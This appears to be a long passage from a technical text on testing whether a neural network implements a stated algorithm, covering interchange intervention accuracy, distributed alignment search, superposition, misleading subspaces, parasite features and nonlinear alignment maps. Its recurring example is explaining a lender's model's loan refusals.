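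The score also depends on which swaps we include. If we keep only the combinations in which B1 differs between base and source, swapping both units still scores 100%, but the score for swapping only h1 drops to 50% and the score for swapping nothing drops to 0%. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues make this choice part of their definition of IIA, which is an average over a stated probability distribution of interventions. An IIA reported without that distribution, or without the score for swapping nothing, is hard to interpret. If the base and the source are always the same input, every swap leaves the network unchanged, and IIA is the share of inputs on which the network and the high-level model agree.

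The third unit of the second hidden layer equals p, so reading it shows without error whether the first pair is equal. But swapping that unit alone gives an IIA of only 62.5%, because the layer's first two units also depend on p and keep their old values. Similarly, in the loan case, finding the debt ratio somewhere in the network wouldn't show that changing it there changes the decision in the way the ratio rule predicts.

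### What a perfect score can miss

One of the matches in the table is an accident. If the base's first pair is (0, 1) and the source's is (1, 0), swapping h1 alone makes h1 and h2 both 1, a state that no input produces. The sum p becomes 2, and the output is 0.02 or 0, depending on the second pair. Both outputs happen to give the right answer. But under the alignment map, h1 = h2 would mean an equal pair, and the source's pair is unequal. IIA counts this swap as a success because it measures only the outputs.

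The definition of abstraction is stricter, since τ covers the intermediate variables too. In a comparison of testing methods on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Erik and co-authors note that an IIA of 100% therefore doesn't guarantee a causal abstraction. Their simplest example is a network whose output never changes. If a lender's model refused everyone, a high-level model with an elaborate affordability check would score 100% as long as it also refused everyone, even if the lender's model made no such check. An IIA of 100% does guarantee an abstraction when the high-level model has only one intermediate variable, but when it has several, the intermediate steps must be examined separately.

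When a high-level model has several variables, we also need to test swapping several at once. Erik and co-authors describe a network with five copies of the same computation that decides by majority. Changing one copy can never change the majority, so an account that wrongly gives the copies different jobs can pass every test that swaps one variable at a time. Swapping more than one at once exposes the error. In our small network, we can take h1 and h2 from one source and h3 and h4 from another. Together with the base, this gives 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 combinations. The output still matches every time, because p and q come from the correct sources.

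### When a variable is spread over several units

The units of the small network can be divided into separate groups, one for each variable, because the researchers chose its weights by hand. In trained networks, the same units often help carry several variables, so no such division works. A *translation* re-describes the network in new variables. It is reversible, so it loses no information, and each state of the network corresponds to exactly one state of the new description.

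Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give an example in which a network answers 1 if two inputs, x1 and x2, are both 1. Its middle layer has two units, whose activations are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

u1 = 0.94·x1 + 0.34·x2

u2 = −0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

The output unit undoes the rotation, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is 2. Neither u1 nor u2 corresponds to x1 by itself. Suppose the base is (0, 1), with activations (0.34, 0.94), and the source is (1, 0), with activations (0.94, −0.34). Copying x1 from the source into the base should produce (1, 1) and an output of 1. If we copy u1 instead, the middle layer becomes (0.94, 0.94), the sum is about 1.77, and the network outputs 0.

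The swap works if we rotate first. Rotating the base's activations back by 20 degrees gives (0, 1). We replace the first number with the source's 1 to get (1, 1), then rotate forward to get activations of about (1.28, 0.60). The network now outputs 1, as predicted. Both units have changed, and neither has the value it had in the source. Researchers call this a distributed interchange intervention, and we can compute its IIA as before.

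Geiger, Harding and Icard call a high-level model an *abstraction-under-translation* of a network if it is a constructive abstraction of some translation of that network. In earlier work, Geiger and other colleagues had needed this flexibility for a network that learned to compare pairs through training, instead of having its weights set by hand. They searched for separate groups of units to match B1 and B2 and found none, but after they rotated a hidden layer, the circuit was an abstraction of the network. A computer can learn such a rotation from examples, and researchers use this method to look for variables in networks too large to work out on paper.

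### Which translations should count?

Geiger, Harding and Icard propose that a system implements a computation only if the computation is an abstraction-under-translation of the system. A reason that fails this condition misdescribes the steps the network takes, even if it summarizes past decisions well. Meeting the condition may not be enough. Some philosophers, for instance, hold that the system's states must also represent the things the computation is about.

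The definition also places no limit on how complicated a translation may be, and Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example that shows why this is uncomfortable. In another circuit for the same task, a variable D1 records whether the first pair is equal. A second variable, D2, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D2, so nothing depends on D1. Even so, this circuit can be translated into the one with B1 and B2 by keeping D1 as B1 and defining B2 as 1 if D1 and D2 match. Under this translation, setting B1 to 1 corresponds to a strange operation on the actual circuit, in which we hold D1 at 1 and also replace the rule for D2 with one that checks only the second pair.

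A lender's network could have the same structure. One unit might record the debt ratio while the rest of the network computes the decision from the application without using that unit. Under a suitable translation, the ratio could still count as a step toward the decision, even though altering that unit alone would not change who gets a loan. An applicant told that "the ratio led to the refusal" would reasonably assume that the network had used the ratio to reach its decision.

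Geiger, Harding and Icard are nevertheless inclined to treat abstraction-under-translation as sufficient for implementing a computation, because it answers what-if questions and identifies ways of controlling the output, as an explanation must on the interventionist account. But they have a reservation about new inputs. If a child uses B1 and B2 to compare pairs of faces, we can expect the child to manage with arrows too, provided the child can tell whether two arrows point the same way. We have much less reason to expect this if B1 and B2 exist only under a contrived translation. For explanations meant to cover unseen cases, they therefore suggest allowing only translations that suit how the system works. For neural networks, those may be the linear ones, such as rotations.

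In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) agree that matching behavior under intervention is necessary but say it is not sufficient, even for rotations and other linear maps. They define abstraction relative to a stated class of maps, which at least makes the choice of class explicit. With no restriction on the class, any network could count as running almost any algorithm that gives the right answers. A claim that a network computes a debt ratio is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of map that links the ratio to the activations, and which inputs and interventions were tested.

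## Finding the high-level variable in a trained network

Researchers set the weights of the small equality network by hand, so they knew which units held B1 and B2. Nobody knows which activations in the lender's model would hold a debt ratio. If the model computes one, it could be at any of the 48 layers, at any token of the application and in any combination of thousands of activations. Someone has to find the most promising place to look before a test of the ratio rule can be very informative.

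### Why a variable seldom has units of its own

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why the units of a trained network often don't match its variables. The first is that some parts of a network give single units no special role. For example, a language model passes a vector from layer to layer, and in principle we could rotate that vector and adjust the neighboring weights so that the model behaves exactly as before but has different units. Training therefore does little to line up a variable with a unit. The second reason applies where each unit passes through its own function, such as max(0, x). This does favor lining them up, but often not strongly enough.

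The other reason is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, a network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Because the features' directions overlap, a feature that is present makes others look slightly present. The network can filter out these errors when they are small. They add up when several features are present together, but this seldom happens if each feature is rare.

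Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a unit can respond to several unrelated things when features are perpendicular to each other but rotated away from the units. Such a response therefore doesn't prove superposition.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Most searches for a high-level variable assume that a network stores its features along directions, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates this hypothesis into two claims. *Linear representation* means that the activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the feature's value. *Linear accessibility* means that a weighted sum of the activations recovers each value, at least approximately.

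The two claims can involve different directions. Suppose a layer with two units stores income along (1, 0) and debt along (0.6, 0.8). An applicant with an income of 2 and a debt of 3, in arbitrary units, has the activations 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, 2.4). Measuring along the income direction gives 3.8, because debt also contributes to the first activation. The weights (1, −0.75) cancel out the debt and give 3.8 − 1.8 = 2, the correct income.

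Accessibility is also the stronger claim. Garg and colleagues prove that for a linear readout to recover every feature, the number of units must grow roughly with the square of the number of features present at once. If any decoding method is allowed, the number of units only has to grow in proportion to the number of features present at once. In both cases, a layer can store far more features than it has units, as long as few are present at the same time.

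A linear feature may need more than one direction. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) cites language models that arrange days and months in a circle, which takes two dimensions. Researchers therefore look for a *subspace*, such as a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent. Some variables may not fit any subspace. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) lists several studies that found non-linear encodings.

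### Distributed alignment search, step by step

In the earlier example with two units, we could swap x1 because we knew that the layer had rotated its inputs by 20 degrees. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, learns the rotation from examples. For the loan model it would work as follows:

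1. Choose a layer, a token position and a subspace size k.
2. Collect pairs of applications and use the high-level model to predict the result of each swap. Let the base applicant earn $4,000 and owe $1,800 a month (45%), and let the source applicant earn $5,000 and owe $1,800 (36%). The ratio rule predicts that the base applicant with the source's ratio gets the loan. The $1,600 rule predicts a refusal, so it needs a search of its own.
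3. Run the network on both applications up to the chosen layer and multiply each activation vector by an orthogonal matrix R. Such a matrix rotates or reflects vectors without stretching them, so it is easy to undo.
4. Replace the first k numbers of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector.
5. Undo the rotation and let the rest of the network run.
6. Compare the output with the high-level model's prediction, and adjust R by gradient descent to make the predicted answer more likely. Repeat this for thousands of pairs.
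7. Compute the IIA on new pairs that had no part in the training.

DAS changes only R and keeps both the network and the high-level model frozen, so it can't teach the network to compute a ratio. But R has 16.8 million entries for a layer of 4,096 activations, and a search that flexible can fit coincidences in its training pairs, so step 7 needs new pairs.

Orthogonal matrices keep perpendicular directions perpendicular, so in the two-unit layer above, no rotation can swap income without disturbing debt. The disturbance should be small in a wide layer if the income and debt directions are nearly perpendicular.

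The simplest way to choose k is to train a separate rotation for each candidate value and keep the best, as in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025). For a layer of 1,024 activations, a full search would take 1,024 training runs. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, avoid this with Boundless DAS, which learns k together with the rotation. At first, the method replaces each rotated number with a blend of its base and source values. During training, each blend shifts toward one or the other, until the method either swaps the number completely or leaves it alone.

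### Equality in a small trained network

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on the same equality task that the hand-built network solves. They trained networks with three hidden layers on 1.92 million examples, until they were always right on objects that weren't in the training data. They then compared three high-level models. The first computes whether the objects in each pair are equal, the second computes this only for the left pair, and the third stores the identity of the first object and does all the computation in the last step. All three give the right answer on every input.

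The table shows the IIA for a network with 16 units per layer and eight dimensions per variable. Chance is 50%.

| Variables in the high-level model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality of both pairs | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Equality of the left pair | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| Identity of the first object | 52% | 53% | 51% |

At the first layer, the network agrees perfectly with the model that compares both pairs. A search through groups of neighboring units reached only 60% for the same model. These figures are the best of three runs and were measured on the pairs used to train the rotation, so they could be too high. A later study repeated the test with separate pairs and newly trained networks, and DAS still averaged 99.7%.

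A subspace with a perfect score may still not contain the high-level variable itself. Geiger and colleagues also studied BERT, an early Google language model, on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace with an IIA of 100% for whether the first word implies the second. They then trained a second rotation inside that subspace and found that half of it held the identity of a single word, with an IIA of up to 98%. BERT had apparently stored the two words rather than the relation between them. The same check on the equality network scored about 51%, so that network had computed whether the objects were equal.

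A subspace that stores income and debt payments as separate values would pass a test for the debt ratio, since swapping both values also swaps their ratio. The stated reason "The network had computed a ratio by layer 24" would then be false, even if the network divides the two numbers later.

### Four possible reasons for Alpaca's answers

Wu and colleagues applied Boundless DAS to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They asked it to say yes if a price fell between two amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and no otherwise. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. The researchers wrote down four procedures that would each solve the task perfectly.

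| Proposed procedure | Variable to find | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the lower limit first | Is the price above the lower limit? | 90% | about 50% |
| Check both limits | Is it above the lower limit? Is it below the upper one? | 86% | about 50% |
| Measure the distance from the middle | The midpoint of the range | 70% | about 60% |
| Store the range as a unit | The two limits together | 72% | about 60% |

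Only the first two procedures fit. They are compatible, because the first is the second without the variable for the upper limit. So if Alpaca outputs "no" for $9.50, the results favor the explanation "the price was above the upper limit" over "the price was too far from the middle of the range", although both correctly describe the price.

An IIA of 86% is close to the most one could expect here. The proposed procedures never make mistakes but Alpaca does, so its mistakes usually lower the IIA of even the right explanation. On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca got wrong, the IIA for checking both limits was still 71%. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model processes these prompts the same way and narrowly misses the right answer. This is useful to know when the disputed decision may be a mistake.

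The subspaces also worked in new settings. A rotation trained on prompts with the range $5.49 to $8.49 scored 95% on prompts with $2.51 to $5.51. Adding irrelevant text, or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no", lowered the IIA for checking both limits only from 86% to 83%. The search is therefore unlikely to have merely found a way to push the output toward a particular word.

### Faster searches

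Alpaca is an old model, but DAS and its variants remain standard. Trying every layer and position with them is slow. In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) reduce the work by first comparing the effects of swaps. For many pairs of inputs, they record how the high-level model's output changes when they swap each variable, and how the network's output changes when they swap each candidate part. They then match variables to parts using *optimal transport*, a mathematical method for matching two collections with the least total mismatch. A part gets a large weight for a variable if swapping the part has similar effects to swapping the variable.

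PLOT can use the matched parts directly or pass the most promising layer to DAS. Chang and colleagues tested it on multiple-choice questions with Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 26 layers. The variables were the position of the correct option and its letter. Running DAS at every layer took about 510 minutes and gave an average IIA of 89.6%. Using PLOT to choose the layers first reduced the search time to 25 minutes and the average IIA to 87.5%.

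On the equality task, PLOT reached 99.3% by swapping individual units without any rotation, while Geiger and colleagues got 60% from groups of units. The gap may be due to their search, which considered only adjacent units, while PLOT can pick any units and adjust how far it moves them. The networks were also different. Small networks may therefore keep a variable in a few scattered units more often than the early results suggested. Rotations still helped on the multiple-choice task, where using the model's own units gave 83.3%.

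### Describing the effect without the algorithm

To train DAS, a researcher needs an algorithm that predicts the result of every swap. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, observe that IIA depends only on the algorithm's output, not on its variables or inner rules. Their method therefore omits the algorithm, and the user instead lists the possible answers and states which of them a swap should produce.

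In one example, the base prompt is a question about the color of coconuts, with options labeled X, C, P and A. The second option is correct. The source prompt is a different question, with options labeled K, B, Q and D, and its fourth option is correct. If a subspace encodes the position of the correct answer, copying its value from the source should make the model answer A, the fourth label in the base. The user does not have to explain how the model finds the correct option. The method also needs no answer key, because it takes its training targets from the frozen model's probabilities.

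With the same data and amount of training, this method and DAS performed about equally well on multiple-choice questions, but this method did better when the model was wrong. Muratore and Mathis tested science questions in which Gemma had answered the source question incorrectly. After the swap, the model gave the source's answer in 85.9% of cases, compared with 72.1% for a subspace trained on the correct answers. Explaining a mistaken decision requires the subspace that encodes the model's actual conclusion. The method is harder to use when the possible answers don't form a short list, and for carrying digits in addition, writing the list already requires solving the problem.

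The observation about IIA also applies to DAS. A network could determine whether payments exceed 40% of income by dividing payments by income and comparing the result with 0.40, or by multiplying income by 0.40 and comparing payments with that amount. If we swap only the variable "over the limit", both procedures always predict the same output and get the same IIA. A high score then supports "the network registered that the applicant was over the limit", but not "the network calculated a ratio". To support the second reason, we would have to find the ratio in the network and swap it.

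### Choosing the layer, position, size and baseline

A layer that is too early, or where the network has already combined the variable with others, usually gives a score near the baseline, as layers 2 and 3 of the equality network did. A layer near the output can give a misleadingly high score because it already holds the decision, so copying activations from an approved applicant produces an approval, whichever variable we meant to swap. In published benchmark results that Muratore and Mathis use for comparison, swapping Gemma's entire vector at the best layer scored 100% for the letter of the answer.

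The pair in step 2 can't expose this problem, because the ratio rule predicts the same decision the source applicant got. We need pairs where the predicted decision differs from the source's, as it does with the relabeled options. If the lender's prompt states the limit, we can vary it. Suppose the base applicant has a ratio of 30% under a 40% limit, and the source applicant has a ratio of 45% under a 50% limit. Both get the loan, but the rule predicts a refusal for the base applicant with the source's ratio. A subspace that carries only the decision would produce an approval.

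The token position matters because a language model processes text from left to right. Wu and colleagues included the token just before the price as a control, since the model couldn't compare a price it hadn't processed. A good score there would have pointed to a fault in the test. Scores were highest shortly after the price, at layer 10, then dropped for a few tokens and rose again at the last one. Someone who tested only the tokens in between could have rejected the correct explanation.

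A subspace that is too small misses part of the variable. In the equality network with 16 units, one dimension per variable gave 88%, two gave 97% and eight gave 100%. If the subspace is too large, it also includes other variables. For the position of the right option in Gemma, swapping the whole vector reached 77% at its best layer, compared with 93% for DAS. The exact size means little in itself. In one run at the same layer of Gemma, the DAS subspace for this variable had 32 dimensions after a full search and 256 after a search guided by PLOT.

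The midpoint procedure's 70% in Alpaca is not far above the baselines. A random rotation reached about 60%, and always giving the most common answer would have scored 66% in a related test. In that test, Wu and colleagues also ran Boundless DAS on an untrained network of the same design, which couldn't do the task, and scored up to 69%. The score fell to 0% when they changed the prompts. Geiger and colleagues likewise found that DAS could raise the IIA of untrained networks if their layers were very wide. A good score can also have other misleading causes, for example a subspace that affects the output through an unrelated route. When a score falls between the baseline and the maximum, researchers need to check which inputs fail.

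Reporting the best result from many layers, positions and sizes also inflates the score. Chang and colleagues use one set of pairs to fit the alignment, a second to choose among the candidates and a third to compute the final IIA. On the equality task, they also report separate scores for pairs where the variable changes and pairs where it stays the same, so that success on easy swaps can't hide failure on the others.

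A low score everywhere doesn't prove the variable is absent. Wu and colleagues point out that the search may miss a variable the network encodes non-linearly, and that it can only test procedures someone has thought of. If no subspace fits the debt ratio, the lender can report that the search found no support for it and list the layers, positions and subspace sizes tried.

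## How a false reason can pass the test

A high-level model can match a network on every interchange intervention and still give the wrong reason for the network's decisions. The test inputs may be too alike to distinguish between two reasons. An intervention may change the output through a route that the network doesn't use on ordinary inputs. The alignment map may be flexible enough to fit almost any reason to almost any network.

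### Two inputs that always agree

Suppose a lender's network has five variables. The input x1 is 1 if the applicant has missed a payment on an earlier loan, and the input x2 is 1 if the applicant rents a home. x3 copies x1, and x4 copies x2. The output x5 copies x3, and a 1 means "refuse". This network refuses people who have missed a payment, and renting doesn't affect the decision.

Suppose that everyone in the lender's files who has missed a payment rents, and everyone else owns a home. Someone proposes renting as the reason for the refusals. In their high-level model, y1 (the applicant rents) sets y2 (a risk flag), and y2 sets y3 (the decision). They align y1 with x2, y2 with x3, and y3 with x5.

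| Applicant (x1, x2) | Intervention | Network (x2, x3, x5) | High-level model (y1, y2, y3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | none | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0 | set x3 and y2 to 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | none | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | set x3 and y2 to 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 (not in the files) | none | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 (not in the files) | none | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

The two models agree on every variable, not just the output, for the applicants in the files. The false reason therefore passes even the stricter test that covers intermediate steps. It would fail only on a homeowner who has missed a payment or a renter who hasn't.

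Adding the condition "among applicants for whom renting and missed payments go together" makes the reason's predictions correct. But the reason still misdescribes how the network handled those applicants, because their missed payments led to the refusals. An applicant who believed the reason and bought a home would be refused again.

The lender can easily test homeownership and missed payments separately by writing an application from a homeowner with a missed payment, even if no such customer exists. Some fields can't be varied independently, such as monthly income and a yearly income that the form calculates from it. The test can't tell their effects apart, so the lender should cite them together.

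Testing more inputs never fully confirms a reason. For any finite set of inputs, one can describe a second network that behaves identically on those inputs but differently on some other input. A reason therefore always rests on an assumption about the untested inputs.

### A route the network does not normally use

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a problem with methods that search for a subspace, such as DAS. The problem arises from a pair of directions. The activations differ between the two inputs along the *disconnected* direction, but nothing later in the network depends on that difference. The two inputs have the same value along the *dormant* direction, but changing that value would alter the output. A direction halfway between these two can appear to carry the variable.

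A network could have a layer with two units, u1 and u2, but make its loan decisions by a route that bypasses this layer. u1 is −1 for applicants over the debt limit and 1 for everyone else, but later layers ignore it. u2 is 0 for every applicant, although the network would approve the loan if u2 were 1. The base applicant is over the limit, with activations (−1, 0), and the source applicant is under it, with activations (1, 0). If this layer held the variable "over the limit", copying the variable's value from the source applicant to the base applicant should produce an approval.

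| What we copy from the source | Activations afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | refuse |
| u1 | (1, 0) | refuse |
| u2 | (−1, 0) | refuse |
| Both units | (1, 0) | refuse |
| The direction (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | approve |

In the last row, the source lies about 0.71 along the direction and the base about −0.71. To copy the source's value, we add 1.41 times the direction, which raises both units by 1. This switches u2 on, although it is off for both applicants. Copying the value along the perpendicular direction, (0.71, −0.71), would lower u2 by 1, so the two effects on u2 cancel when we copy the whole layer. It is therefore a warning sign if copying a subspace works but copying the whole layer has no effect.

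Disconnected directions are common in language models. Each layer contains a block that expands a vector and then shrinks it with a matrix. If the matrix turns 3,000 numbers into 750, at least 2,250 independent directions have no effect on the result.

Makelov and colleagues found a misleading result from DAS on the John-and-Mary task, in which a model has to name the person who receives something. DAS found a direction inside one of the model's blocks that seemed to encode the position of the names, although earlier work had shown that the block contributes almost nothing to the task. The researchers also found a direction that does encode the position, and confirmed it with experiments that went beyond its effect on the final answer. They expect misleading directions like the first to be less common in the vector that passes from layer to layer than inside the blocks.

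The same mathematics may explain why researchers can change a fact that a model outputs, such as a landmark's location, by slightly editing a single weight matrix that doesn't store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit can work by activating a pathway that is normally dormant. Being able to change an output by editing one part of a network is therefore weak evidence that the network normally computes the output there.

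Wu, Geiger and colleagues published a reply in 2024. *Parasite Features*, by Sutter and colleagues, summarizes them as arguing that an intervention isn't flawed merely because it uses directions that later layers ignore. A genuine feature's direction is seldom at right angles to all of these, so it usually has an ignored part too. Suppose that u2 in the two-unit layer was also −1 for applicants over the limit and 1 for the others, and that the network based its decision on u2. The direction (0.71, 0.71) would then be a reasonable place to locate the variable, even though half of it has no effect. This layer differs from the earlier one because u2 varies with the debt limit even without an intervention, which a researcher can check directly.

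Geiger is also an author of the later published version of the paper that the reply criticizes, so the dispute was narrower than it may seem. But the problem has a broader form. In what Sutter and colleagues call a *parasite feature*, the map joins two directions that the network regularly uses for unrelated purposes. A lender's network might record the applicant's postcode in one direction, to address a letter, while a separate direction determines the decision. A map that joins them would make "refused because of the postcode" pass the test. The activations after the swap might even look ordinary, because other applications produce similar ones.

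Sutter and colleagues produced such a feature on purpose. They looked in Pythia 1B, a small language model, for a rule that nobody expects it to follow: singular verbs after masculine subjects ("The man next to the counter is") and plural verbs after feminine ones ("The woman next to the counter are"). They found a map under which swapping the subject's gender pushed the model strongly toward the matching verb. This map could stretch and skew two of the rotated numbers, and a plain rotation had less effect.

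Their second case is more worrying because the proposed reason was plausible. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and one hypothesis in a published benchmark was that it computes whether to carry a one. With 27 + 64 as the base and 18 + 11, which needs no carry, as the source, the swap should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find the carry variable, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded.

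Several checks suggest that the model doesn't use what the map found. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was perpendicular to the direction that moved the answer by ten. In a genuine case, where the verb depends on whether the subject is singular or plural, the two directions could coincide. Removing the two-dimensional subspace from Llama lowered its accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random subspaces left it at 99.12% on average. This is strong evidence but not proof, because models can compensate for missing parts. The same kind of map could also make a "carry" add a number other than ten, which no correct method of addition does.

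### An alignment map that does the work itself

The maps so far were linear or nearly so. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues allow any reversible map from a layer's activations to a new set of variables. They prove that a suitable map then exists for any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

1. One can list the possible inputs, if need be in an endless list. This holds for texts and digital images.
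2. Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, so the network never loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would produce it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the same answers as the algorithm on every input.

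Under such a map, the IIA is 100%. The first pair of applicants we used to distinguish the own-merit rule from the two-check rule shows why. For this pair, the own-merit rule predicts a refusal when we copy OWN from the source, while the two-check rule predicts an approval when we copy CREDIT.

We can build a map that confirms whichever rule we like. The map turns a layer's activations into new variables, each holding a number that identifies the entire application. We label one variable OWN or CREDIT. The label is trivially accurate, because the whole application determines either value. If we swap nothing, undoing the map restores the original activations, and the network decides as usual.

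After we swap the labeled variable, it identifies the source applicant, while the other variables still identify the base applicant. No real application produces this combination, so we can choose which activations it becomes when we undo the map. We work out what our chosen rule predicts and pick activations that make the network give that answer. The third condition guarantees that such activations exist, and the proof shows that there are always enough unused ones. We have then built the rule into the map, whether or not the network follows it.

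The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can find such a map from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues tried to find one, using small reversible neural networks as maps. On the equality task, rotations had found the correct variables in early layers of a trained network but not in the third. The flexible maps scored close to 100% at all three layers. On an untrained network, which can't do the task, they still scored over 80%.

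One exception was the high-level model that stores the identity of the first object, which stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. The activations did contain the information, since no two of 1.28 million different inputs produced the same activations. The map could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly but not the full training set, which suggests that it was too small to hold the table of cases it would have needed.

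Sutter and colleagues also tested networks whose algorithm they knew. The task was to compute "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", where each letter stands for the claim that two objects are equal. The team trained some networks to hold the intermediate values of this formula and others to hold those of an equivalent one, "Q and (P or R)". With rotations, the correct formula scored about 100%, and the wrong one scored roughly 75% in networks trained on the first formula and 65% in those trained on the second. With flexible maps, the wrong formula did about as well as the correct one. Such a map would therefore be almost no help in choosing between the own-merit and two-check rules.

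The results for language models are more extreme. On the John-and-Mary task, the proposed algorithm determines whether the names follow the pattern "A and B ... A gave to" or "A and B ... B gave to", then picks the name that isn't repeated. Flexible maps aligned this algorithm with untrained Pythia models of every size tested, with an IIA of 100%. They also aligned it with the two smallest trained models, which never learn the task, although less accurately than with the untrained ones.

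Training did reduce how complicated the map had to be. The largest model tested, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A reversible network of eight layers fitted the model almost perfectly throughout training. Maps of one or two layers became good enough only later, and rotations came close to 100% only in the fully trained model.

In those tests, new sentences could contain names used to train the map. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing, even complex maps showed no alignment with the untrained 410-million-parameter model. The trained model still reached 100% with a flexible map and a fairly high score with a rotation. The untrained model's earlier perfect score had apparently depended on particular names.

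A researcher who allows only linear maps may miss a variable that the network encodes nonlinearly, but allowing every map makes it possible to confirm almost anything. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity, and they advise using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear features.

### An older argument about walls and programs

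Philosophers had met a similar problem decades earlier. If a physical object runs a program whenever its states can be matched with the program's states in the right order, then almost any object runs a program. John Searle suggested that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time. The wall's molecules pass through a long series of states, and someone could pair each state with a step of the program. Hilary Putnam had made a similar argument in 1988. Philosophers call these *triviality arguments* because they imply that, by this definition, saying an object runs a program tells us almost nothing about it.

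A common answer to triviality arguments was to set stricter conditions for a match between program and object. David Chalmers required each part of the program's state to have its own counterpart in the object, with the right causal relations between them. Geiger, Harding and Icard see the theorem about neural networks as a stronger triviality argument because it holds even under conditions of that kind. The contrived map also correctly predicts what would happen if a variable had a different value.

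Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept that the network then implements the algorithm, but they deny that every true statement of this kind is a good explanation. They find it hard to see what more we could ask for than such a statement if we cared only about one fixed set of inputs and one unchanging network. But people usually observe a small sample of a system's behavior and want to know what it will do in other cases, or after further training. The task is often open-ended too.

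On this view, a good reason helps people predict behavior they have not yet seen. The map in the proof doesn't help with this, because extending it to a new applicant requires first working out what the rule predicts for every swap involving that applicant, then choosing the activations to match. The test with separate names supports this view, since the alignment that failed to carry over was with a network that had learned nothing.

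They also note that some of these maps are hard to learn. This difficulty does little to stop a false reason from passing the test, because the flexible maps failed for the model that stores the first object's identity but succeeded for several other algorithms.

### Do internal variables predict new behavior?

If a reason identifies something the network uses, it should help predict the network's behavior on unfamiliar inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tried to predict whether a model's answer would be right, using variables that DAS or similar methods had located on familiar inputs. Their five tasks included the John-and-Mary task, factual questions, multiple-choice exams, and Alpaca's task of judging whether a price falls between two amounts.

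The researchers changed each task in ways that shouldn't matter but lower the model's accuracy. In the price task, for example, they replaced the dollar sign with the Turkish lira sign. The correct answer depends only on the numbers, so a model that compares them by a general method should still answer correctly.

Their more successful method, *counterfactual simulation*, runs the model on the new prompt and records its answer and the value in the located subspace. It then copies that value into runs on several familiar prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. If those runs now tend to give the answer the model gave to the new prompt, the variable determines the answer regardless of the surrounding text. The model is then probably handling the new prompt by its usual method, and its answer is more likely to be right. A second method, *value probing*, measures how clearly the variable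 takes one of its possible values rather than lying near the boundary between two.

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's own confidence and with predictors trained on activations chosen without regard to their causal role. They measured how often each method ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one, so guessing would score 50%. On familiar inputs, the causal methods did about as well as the model's confidence or slightly better. On unfamiliar inputs, counterfactual simulation scored 13.84% higher on average than earlier methods.

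This only partly supports the answer from Geiger, Harding and Icard. Huang and colleagues compared causal variables with other features of the activations, not a true reason with a false one that had passed the same tests. They also predicted whether an answer was correct, whereas a loan decision may have no agreed correct answer. The measurement could still help a lender by showing whether a disputed refusal depended on the same internal variable as ordinary refusals.

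A false reason can also pass a test on new inputs. The parasite feature for carrying worked on held-out sums, and the flexible maps reached over 80% on unseen examples in an untrained network. In both cases the new inputs were of the same kind as the old ones.

### Controls for a stated reason

A lender who claims that the debt ratio led to a refusal can begin by repeating the search where it should fail, first on an untrained network of the same design, with the same kind of map, amount of data and choice of layers. If the ratio rule scores nearly as well there, the score reveals little about the trained network. This control may miss parasite features, which depend on directions created during training, so the lender can also search the trained network for an implausible rule, such as one that refuses loans to people whose employer has a long name. If the ratio passes both comparisons,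 removing its subspace should change decisions that supposedly depend on it.

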